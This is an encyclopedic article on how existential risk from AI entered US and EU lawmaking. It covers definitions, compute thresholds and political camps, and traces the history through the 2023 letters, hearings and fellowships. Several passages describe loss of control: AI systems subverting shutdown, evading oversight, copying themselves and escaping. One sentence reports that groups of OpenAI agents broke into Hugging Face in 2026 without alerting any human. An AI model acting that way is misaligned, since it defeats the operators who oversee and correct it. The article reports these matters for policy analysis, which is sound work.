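# Existential risk from AI in Washington and Brussels: who put it on the agenda, who fought it, and what became law

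## What lawmakers mean by existential risk from AI, and how the two capitals make rules

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about the idea for years before legislators took much notice. Since 2023 it has come up in congressional hearings, state legislation, negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and American election campaigns. Critics say the danger is speculative, or that rules meant to prevent it would do more harm than the danger itself.

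The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 paper *Existential Risks* applied it to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition matters for AI because it covers a future in which people survive but AI systems permanently hold all effective power. The definition excludes disasters from which humanity could recover, which Bostrom calls "endurable" risks. His examples are a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar needlessly high and treats mass suffering short of extinction as a lesser class of risk. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, identifies a problematic edge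 case in which Earth becomes uninhabitable but the definition doesn't count this as existential because people have settled comfortably on other planets.

### Loss of control and misuse

Writers on AI usually describe two routes to a catastrophe on this scale. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. In misuse, people use AI to cause harm, for example by making a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, classes biological and chemical weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Laws can partly address misuse through restrictions on access and criminal penalties for the people responsible. A loss of control may have no culprit, so laws against it have to rely on the developer's testing, monitoring and ability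 to shut the system down.

Misuse is also easier to believe in, since it requires no assumption about what an AI system might pursue on its own. There was less evidence for loss of control when the 2026 review appeared in February. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists abilities that would make it more likely, including evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. Computer Weekly reported that the reviewers judged AI systems not yet capable of causing it. They made that judgement before the summer of 2026, when groups of OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human.

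Lawmakers have not agreed on what counts as losing control of AI. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no common one. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, covers a system that subverts its own shutdown, but also one that merely "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that includes a coding assistant that edits a file its user had put off limits. The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, does not require the loss of control to be irreversible, whereas the International AI Safety Report's definition includes having no clear way to regain control.

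Stix and colleagues sorted loss-of-control scenarios by severity and by how hard they would be to interrupt. They call the mildest cases "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people could still contain, though with difficulty, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and as grave as human extinction. Only strict loss of control is an existential risk in Bostrom's sense. They left out the disempowerment of humanity because they considered it too uncertain to place, although Bostrom's definition includes it.

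### Why the statutes use other words

Laws rarely use the word "existential". Most American bills refer to "catastrophic" risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage, though the figures vary from bill to bill. The AI Act refers to "systemic" risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission includes "risks related to loss of control over the model" in that category, along with risks to safety and fundamental rights.

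This vocabulary makes majorities possible. A senator who regards talk of extinction as science fiction can vote for a bill against AI-assisted bioweapons, and so can a colleague who expects machines to surpass humanity within ten years, because the bill requires the same companies to run the same tests. A vote for such a law is therefore poor evidence of what the legislator believes about extinction, yet many claims about the influence of safety advocates rest on such votes.

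The shared words also have more than one meaning. The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risks" for effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, and lists loss of control under malfunctions. The meaning of "safety" varies even more. In *The AI Factions*, a Higher Ground Institute guide to American AI politics, Kate Gage writes that it means extinction to one camp, bias and discrimination to another, and the protection of children to a third. Much of the technology industry's right wing, she writes, sees it as a disguise for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain.

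### How a compute threshold works

A law on the most capable models has to identify them, preferably before anyone has released them. Legislators have mostly relied on a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Developers can estimate that number in advance. For large language models of the standard "dense" design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the approximation

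C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the total number of operations, P the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training run. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

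That is more than three times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of 10^26, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order and in California's bills on frontier models. The model is therefore subject to the stricter European duties but does not meet the American definitions.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. One of its worked examples assumes Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their peak speed. At that rate, the model above would need about 20 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for about 12 weeks.

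If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic training data and keeps the best ten, the Commission wants the total to include the computation used to generate all 100. It does not require developers to count safety evaluations. Nor does it require them to count the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one, so a small model can gain much of a large model's ability and stay under the threshold.

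The European Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model that crosses the 10^25 threshold is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model does not belong in the category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and it must adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

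### Washington and Brussels

In Washington, a bill becomes law if the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of both chambers vote to override a veto. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the Senate's 100 members to end debate, so a minority can block them. Sponsors of contested provisions therefore like to attach them to legislation that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill. Presidents can act faster by executive order, which instructs the federal government without a vote in Congress, but a successor can revoke the order just as quickly. Federal agencies can bind companies only where a statute gives them the authority. Without that authority, they can publish standards, test models with their makers' consent, and set conditions for government contracts.

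States also pass AI laws, and where Congress has not acted, those may be the only laws a developer faces. Much of the American dispute has been about preemption, which is Congress's power to override state laws. A federal "floor" leaves stricter state laws in place, while a "ceiling" overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal money from them. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) that the order had "neutered" the states. That overstates its legal effect, because an executive order can make a state law expensive to keep, but it takes a court or Congress to set the law aside.

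In Brussels, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, each agree on amendments. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission in trilogues, closed talks that produce a compromise text and leave little public record of who conceded what. Parliament and the Council vote on that text. Once adopted, a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state.

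Much of the substance is settled after that vote. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models applied a year later, and the Commission's power to fine their providers began on 2 August 2026. In between, officials and outside experts wrote the guidelines and the code of practice that explain what the duties require of companies. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the law, through its AI Office, and it has said it will follow the guidelines' interpretation. In Washington, opponents of a rule can block it at any one of several points. In Brussels, a Commission proposal usually becomes law in some form, so lobbyists concentrate on its wording and continue their work well after adoption.

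### The camps

Safety advocates want binding rules because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) names among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current systems, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Advocates argue that companies are building systems they do not know how to control, and that precautions cannot wait for proof because no one could recover from an error that ended in extinction. Much of their funding comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that came to see advanced AI as one of the gravest threats to future generations. Within the camp, Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants development to stop, while the funder Coefficient Giving and the company Anthropic disagree.

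Anthropic is also the clearest case of an AI company that asks for some rules. It sells frontier models and funds campaigns for binding duties on the firms that make them. Sincere worry and commercial interest are hard to tell apart here, since a testing requirement costs little to a company that already tests and more to a smaller rival. People at OpenAI are on both sides. Its president, Greg Brockman, co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections) that campaigns against candidates who want regulation. An OpenAI employee was the largest single donor to Guardrails Alliance, a committee on the opposing side.

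Prominent light-touch advocates, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House adviser David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hold that new rules on AI development would do more harm than good. They expect AI to bring large gains in medicine and productivity, and say delay would postpone those gains for people who need them now. Andreessen points out that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed. Light-touch advocates also argue that regulation entrenches the biggest firms, and that slowing AI development in the United States would give China the lead.

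Present-harm critics, the best known of whom is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, want regulation to address the harm AI already does, including biased hiring and policing tools, surveillance, exploitation of workers and environmental damage from data centres. Victims of these harms can testify about them. Some of these critics think that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence draws attention away from those people and lets companies escape responsibility for what they sell today.

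The populists of left and right care most about who holds power over the technology. Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* reports that Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, calls the heads of the leading AI firms "the four horsemen of the apocalypse". In September 2026 he and Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont socialist, both demanded severe restrictions at a Washington conference. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted to slow development, create a national regulator and exclude China completely from American AI. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* places Hawley and the governors of Florida and Utah among the right's sceptics, whose worries range from jobs to family life.

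The labels "pro-regulation" and "anti-regulation" do not match these divisions neatly. Light-touch advocates who oppose state rules are asking Congress for a federal statute to override those rules. Present-harm critics and safety advocates want to regulate the same companies, but compete for legislative time. Informed observers also disagree about how to classify some groups. The American Conservative describes Alliance for a Better Future as a socially conservative policy group and quotes its adviser on the dangers of unconstrained AI, while Gage's post-election edition of *The AI factions* (2026) lists it as a pro-AI group allied with the technology industry's right wing.

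### Three kinds of influence

A camp that claims success may have got a subject discussed, got wording into law, or changed votes, and each of these leaves different evidence.

Speeches and hearings show little more than that a subject is on the agenda. Humans First, a group that claims to speak for Trump's base on AI, has drawn national coverage, yet an unnamed source told Axios (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026) that nobody in the group has any access or influence in the White House. The source had reason to belittle the group, but national coverage alone doesn't show that it has access.

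The evidence for wording in law is the text itself, compared with earlier drafts. Loss of control appears in California's SB 53, which is in force, and in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which is only a proposal. People who play no part in elections can have a great deal of influence here. Gage describes a faction of "pragmatists" who shape bills and spend nothing on campaigns. In *The Devil You Know*, Anton Leicht writes that the technology industry's right wing had a comparable advantage inside the administration, where its expertise and commercial ties gave it an outsized say over policies that few voters were following. He doubts that this amounts to lasting power because, unlike the Christian right, the group brings no bloc of voters.

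Changed votes are the hardest to establish, both in legislatures and in elections. The coalition against the 2025 moratorium stretched from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Bannon, and a senator could join it out of concern for children, states' rights or human survival. In November 2026, all ten candidates whom two populist committees set out to defeat lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

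## Before ChatGPT: the first official encounters, 2014 to 2022

Bostrom's 2002 paper had circulated mainly among philosophers and futurists, but his book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached people with money and access to politicians. Bostrom argued that a machine able to improve its own design might pass quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that intelligence alone would not give it humane goals. Almost any goal would give the machine reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, he argued, so a badly chosen goal could lead to human extinction even if nobody intended it. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) presented the book's subject to futures researchers as a matter of responsible innovation, the study of how societies can steer new technologies.

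Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and many leading AI researchers signed it. Because the letter asked for no law and did not mention extinction, both researchers who thought superintelligence a fantasy and people who feared it could sign. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. The campaign addressed laboratories and donors, and had no proposal for legislators.

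Few officials were equipped to take up existential risk from AI. Baum (2016) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that computer scientists had less of a tradition of policy work than biotechnologists or nuclear engineers, that libertarian views were common in the industry, and that AI companies paid too well for many experts to leave for government. The theorists also had no bill to offer. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) called superintelligence a "speculative prospect" and listed considerations that long-term policy should weigh.

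### The White House report of 2016

In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-hosted five public workshops on AI and invited written comments. It received 161, including some from safety advocates that MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) discusses. The resulting report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), devotes less than a page to superintelligence. It describes without ridicule a scenario in which AI systems design better AI systems until machines race far ahead of people, leaving humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", but concludes that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

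Part of their reasoning was about timing. They accepted what they took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that AI with the full range of human abilities was at least decades away, and the covering letter called it very unlikely within 20 years. A footnote gives the example of Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who predicted in 1957 that computers would beat humans at chess within a decade, when it took four. They also doubted that an "intelligence explosion" was likely or even possible, and thought machine intelligence might keep rising gradually after it passed the human level.

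Their main argument was that, for the near to medium term, the right policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. They wanted government to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and to pay for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This was a good argument in 2016, when hardly anyone was asking Congress to license or stop the training of AI models, but it no longer worked once the two kinds of worry called for different measures. For example, a privacy law does not make a developer test whether its model can evade oversight, and safety rules for self-driving cars do not limit the computing power a laboratory may use.

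Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected that officials had repeated a comparison between AI and mobile computing. He thought AI was more comparable to the first appearance of life on Earth, and suspected that the officials knew better but did not want to alarm the public.

### Musk and the governors

Obama left office three months after the report, and the next prominent warning went to the states. On 15 July 2017 Musk told the National Governors Association, meeting in Rhode Island, that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and that he wanted swift and decisive government intervention (Morris, 2017). He argued that governments usually regulate a technology after it has hurt people, and that with AI this would be too late. He admitted that the danger would seem unreal to the public until they saw robots killing people in the street.

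Musk told the governors that he had access to "the very most cutting edge AI", but he could not show them what worried him. He was in effect asking for their trust, at a time when the most celebrated AI system in the world played the board game Go. He also had a stake in AI, having co-founded the AI laboratory OpenAI in 2015, and Tesla was developing self-driving cars. According to AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017), he began by asking some of the governors to lift state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.

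The governors disagreed about how to respond to the warning. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat, said he had spent more time thinking about it than about anything else he heard that weekend, and Spokane Public Radio's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reported that he was looking into how states could respond. Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican who had made a point of cutting regulation, was surprised to hear a call for rules before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. His objection was reasonable, since Musk had brought no proposal that a legislature could debate, and his first suggestion was that government should learn more. Critics in the industry included Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, as Fortune (2017) reported. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, under another governor, but it dealt with discrimination by automated systems.

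### What the European drafts lost

A year before Musk's speech, Mady Delvaux, a socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, had put the warning into an official text. In the *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), she wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". She added that if humanity did not prepare, this could challenge its capacity to control its own creation and perhaps also "to ensure the survival of the species".

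The legal affairs committee cut most of the sentence. An amendment of October 2016, preserved by the database Parltrack (2016), would have kept the reference to survival but moved the danger to "some future point" and replaced preparation with close monitoring. The committee went further and removed the few decades, the loss of control and the survival of the species before most members had a chance to vote on them. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee sent to the full chamber in January, contains only the statement that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity".

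Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. The final text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), still calls for humans to have control over intelligent machines "at all times" and for research into possible long-term risks. But members added a wish not to stifle innovation, which was missing from Delvaux's opening. They kept her proposal to start with civil liability, the question of who pays when a robot causes damage, for which courts already had rules. The resolution only asked the Commission to propose legislation.

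In 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people to write ethics guidelines for AI. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member assigned to help draft "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. His examples, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, were autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. By his account, the group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, first asked whether the words "non-negotiable" could be removed. Industry representatives and other members who wanted a more positive vision then insisted, he wrote, on removing the term "red lines" as well. The guidelines of April 2019 refer instead to "critical concerns".

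AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* gives a similar account from another member, the consumer advocate Ursula Pachl. She held Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl responsible for the removal. Bonefeld-Dahl, who declined to comment, headed DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. AlgorithmWatch also reported that a section on long-term risks, in which Metzinger and others had warned about extremely intelligent systems, disappeared completely. That slightly overstates the cut, because the guidelines kept a short paragraph that treats longer-term concerns as hypothetical and recommends assessing them regularly. But the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who worked with Metzinger on some of the writing, confirmed in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that their text was not included.

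These accounts come from people who lost the argument, and the industry members have not given theirs in comparable detail. Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise of which he was "not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject, in a verdict reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He was harsher about the Commission's White Paper of February 2020. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, he and his colleague Mark Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did turn one of the red lines into a ban, on public authorities scoring citizens, but it had no rules on long-term risk.

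### Congress orders a study

The first American statute to define existential risk began as a disaster-preparedness bill, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced in June 2022. The Senate's homeland security committee approved it by voice vote in August. The separate bill died in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), but Congress included its substance in the annual defence act, which became law on 23 December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

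The U.S. Code now defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This is narrower than Bostrom's definition because it leaves out lasting disempowerment. Disempowerment could still qualify as a global catastrophic risk, which covers events that significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. The Act lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. These definitions do not name AI, but the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), described AI as a potential emerging risk if people abused it. That describes misuse, but the word "accidental" in the Act could also cover loss of control.

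Portman and Peters had wanted an interagency committee, co-chaired by a representative of the president, to do the work. The final version gave the work to the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, and required them to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. It required nothing of companies, and the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills, found no mandates on the private sector.

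The Act shows that politicians sometimes respond to a danger before something goes wrong. Congress ordered officials to study supervolcanoes, although none had erupted in living memory. Before ChatGPT, warnings about AI led to research, monitoring and a place on a list of hazards, all of which placed little burden on developers, but not to duties for the people who build AI. One possible explanation is that there was nothing yet to regulate, and Ducey's reaction fits that. Another is industry resistance, for which Brussels offers some evidence, because lobbyists fought over two words in the expert group's guidelines even though the guidelines were voluntary. Washington also had few safety advocates until donors began to fund policy fellows there. That money arrived at about the same time as ChatGPT, so it is hard to say how much of the later change was due to a visible product.

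Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned their assessment from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the government. The law required expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years, and for some hazards these are easy to produce. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, put the annual probability of a volcanic super-eruption at 6.7 × 10^-5. Over 30 years that comes to

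30 × 6.7 × 10^-5 ≈ 0.002,

or about one chance in 500. In their summary of the AI risk they gave no such number. They called the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and dependent on human decisions about safety and use, with little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling to go on. Numbers would not necessarily have helped, since the estimates they found for a nuclear war this century ran from negligible to more than 80%.

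They did take the possibility seriously. They wrote that AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, and could result in "human disempowerment". Their options for making a catastrophe less likely include pausing AI development until safety protocols are in place. They listed response and recovery measures such as food stockpiles and evacuation for the other hazards, but marked AI "not applicable" because nobody knew what the disaster would look like. They advised governments to plan where the evidence is adequate and to fund research where it isn't, while allowing for uncertainties that no research will resolve.

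The report was due in December 2023. RAND announced it in a newsletter of 31 October 2024, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, a year after Biden signed his executive order on AI.

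## Washington in 2023: open letters, hearings and Biden's executive order

Congress ordered its study of existential risk in December 2022 with hardly any public discussion of AI. At a White House briefing on 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that without an indefinite pause in AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die", and people laughed. On 6 December that year Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, invited the institute's chief executive to a forum with senators, and the forum's title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

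ChatGPT explains part of the change, since politicians could now try the technology themselves. But its ability to write passable speeches did not by itself suggest that AI could cause human extinction. Senators needed to hear that idea from people they took seriously, and in 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies were willing to endorse it publicly.

### Two letters, ten weeks apart

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter on AI research, published a far more demanding one. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation or build minds that might replace them, and whether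 machines should spread propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, but it did not use the word "extinction". It also called on governments to provide new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power, watermarks, audits, liability for harm and money for safety research.

A week later Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most respected researchers in the field, also signed. Musk had incorporated a rival to OpenAI, xAI, less than two weeks before the letter appeared, so he had an interest in slowing OpenAI down. Fortune reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not seeking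 a ban on AI research or on products already on the market. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors, whose paper the letter cited as evidence, objected that the letter left out the harm AI was already doing.

No laboratory paused, and no government forced one to. The organisers had asked companies to give up something valuable on a date the companies had not chosen, and the heads of the leading laboratories did not sign.

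The second letter asked for much less. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported more than 300 signatories that day. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei), as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to talk freely about the danger. Executives of Microsoft and Google signed, but none from Meta did. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists a sitting member of Congress, the California Democrat Ted Lieu.

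The organisers said that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many shared that concern, meaning that everyone would know it was widely shared and know that everyone else knew. A researcher who privately feared extinction may have kept quiet for fear of looking like a crank. The list of signatories showed that researcher, and any senator, that the fear was ordinary among leading figures in the field. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the signatories a "historic coalition".

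The 2015 open letter mentioned neither extinction nor legislation. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 warned of extinction but still did not mention legislation, so companies could easily sign it without committing to a pause, a test or a law. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy, and calling a product dangerous enough to end humanity does make it sound powerful. That suspicion fits the executives who signed better than it fits Hinton or Bengio, who had no model to sell.

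### Altman asks for a licence

On 16 May, two weeks before he signed, Altman testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. He had dined with about 60 members of the House the evening before. He asked the senators to create a federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He also proposed independent audits and tests of whether a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping onto other computers.

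The exchange about extinction was brief and rather awkward. Blumenthal read out a line Altman had written in 2015, calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have had the effect on jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". At this point neither Blumenthal nor Altman seemed eager to discuss the end of humanity in a Senate hearing.

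Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall a company coming before the committee to plead for regulation. Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to close the market, because it could expect to obtain a licence while later competitors might find it harder. Altman said that smaller companies and open-source projects should be exempt from licensing. The companies at the hearing also disagreed about how to regulate AI. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

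The same subcommittee heard Bengio, Amodei and Russell on 25 July, and they were more direct than the earlier witnesses. Bengio said he used to expect human-level AI in decades or even centuries but now thought it might come within a few years. Russell wanted a regulator able to take a system off the market if it broke into other computers or copied itself. Amodei concentrated on misuse and gave the most concrete warning of the day. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying what its models could contribute to a biological attack, and he told senators that within two or three years AI might supply the steps that non-experts were missing.

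On 8 September Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for legislation that would have created an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Companies could have been sued for harm their models caused, and the outline also included export controls and protections for children. The licensing Altman had called for was now part of a bipartisan proposal, along with measures he had not asked for. Four days later Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told the two senators that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction.

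Meanwhile the White House had settled for voluntary commitments. On 21 July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test models before release, protect model weights (the parameters a thief would need to run the model) and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments that referred to particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and none of the commitments carried its own penalties.

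### Schumer's forums

Schumer thought ordinary hearings would be too slow, so he held nine private "AI Insight Forums" instead with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. More than 60 senators attended the first, on 13 September. The guests included Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and by his account everyone raised a hand. The question was so broad that Zuckerberg and a union president could both say yes without agreeing on any specific rule. Hawley stayed away and called the event a giant cocktail party for big technology companies.

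Most of the later forums dealt with other subjects, such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The eighth, on 6 December, was about long-term risk. Participants included Bengio, Russell, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Madry of OpenAI. Schumer also invited people who thought fears of doomsday were misplaced, including the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the venture capitalist Martin Casado. Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO union federation had other concerns. The forum showed that senators considered extinction a proper subject for debate, but not that they thought it likely.

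The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024. They recommended that the government gradually increase its spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year. They did not propose a licence, and left legislation to the committees.

### The fellows and their funders

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for AI fellows in key offices. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. More than a dozen fellows worked in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had one working on AI or a related issue. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

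Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Another of the couple's foundations, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

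Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest in fellows writing rules for an industry in which their funder had a stake. The AI researcher Deborah Raji, quoted by the conservative magazine The New American, argued that only a few rich companies could cope with a licensing regime, and that these were the companies in Open Philanthropy's network. Moskovitz later moved his Anthropic stake, by then worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

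Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for ideology and leaves their work to the offices that host them. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, described Horizon as a separate organisation whose founders had started the fellowship while working as consultants to the foundation, until they could set up on their own. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That split makes it hard to call the fellowship partisan, though a funder seeking influence in Congress would also benefit from ties to both parties.

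Open Philanthropy published the names of its first class of 15 fellows, who were more varied than either side's account suggests. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and only two to Congress. One studied fairness in public services at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. Heinrich's fellow was an astrophysicist who had worked for Nvidia.

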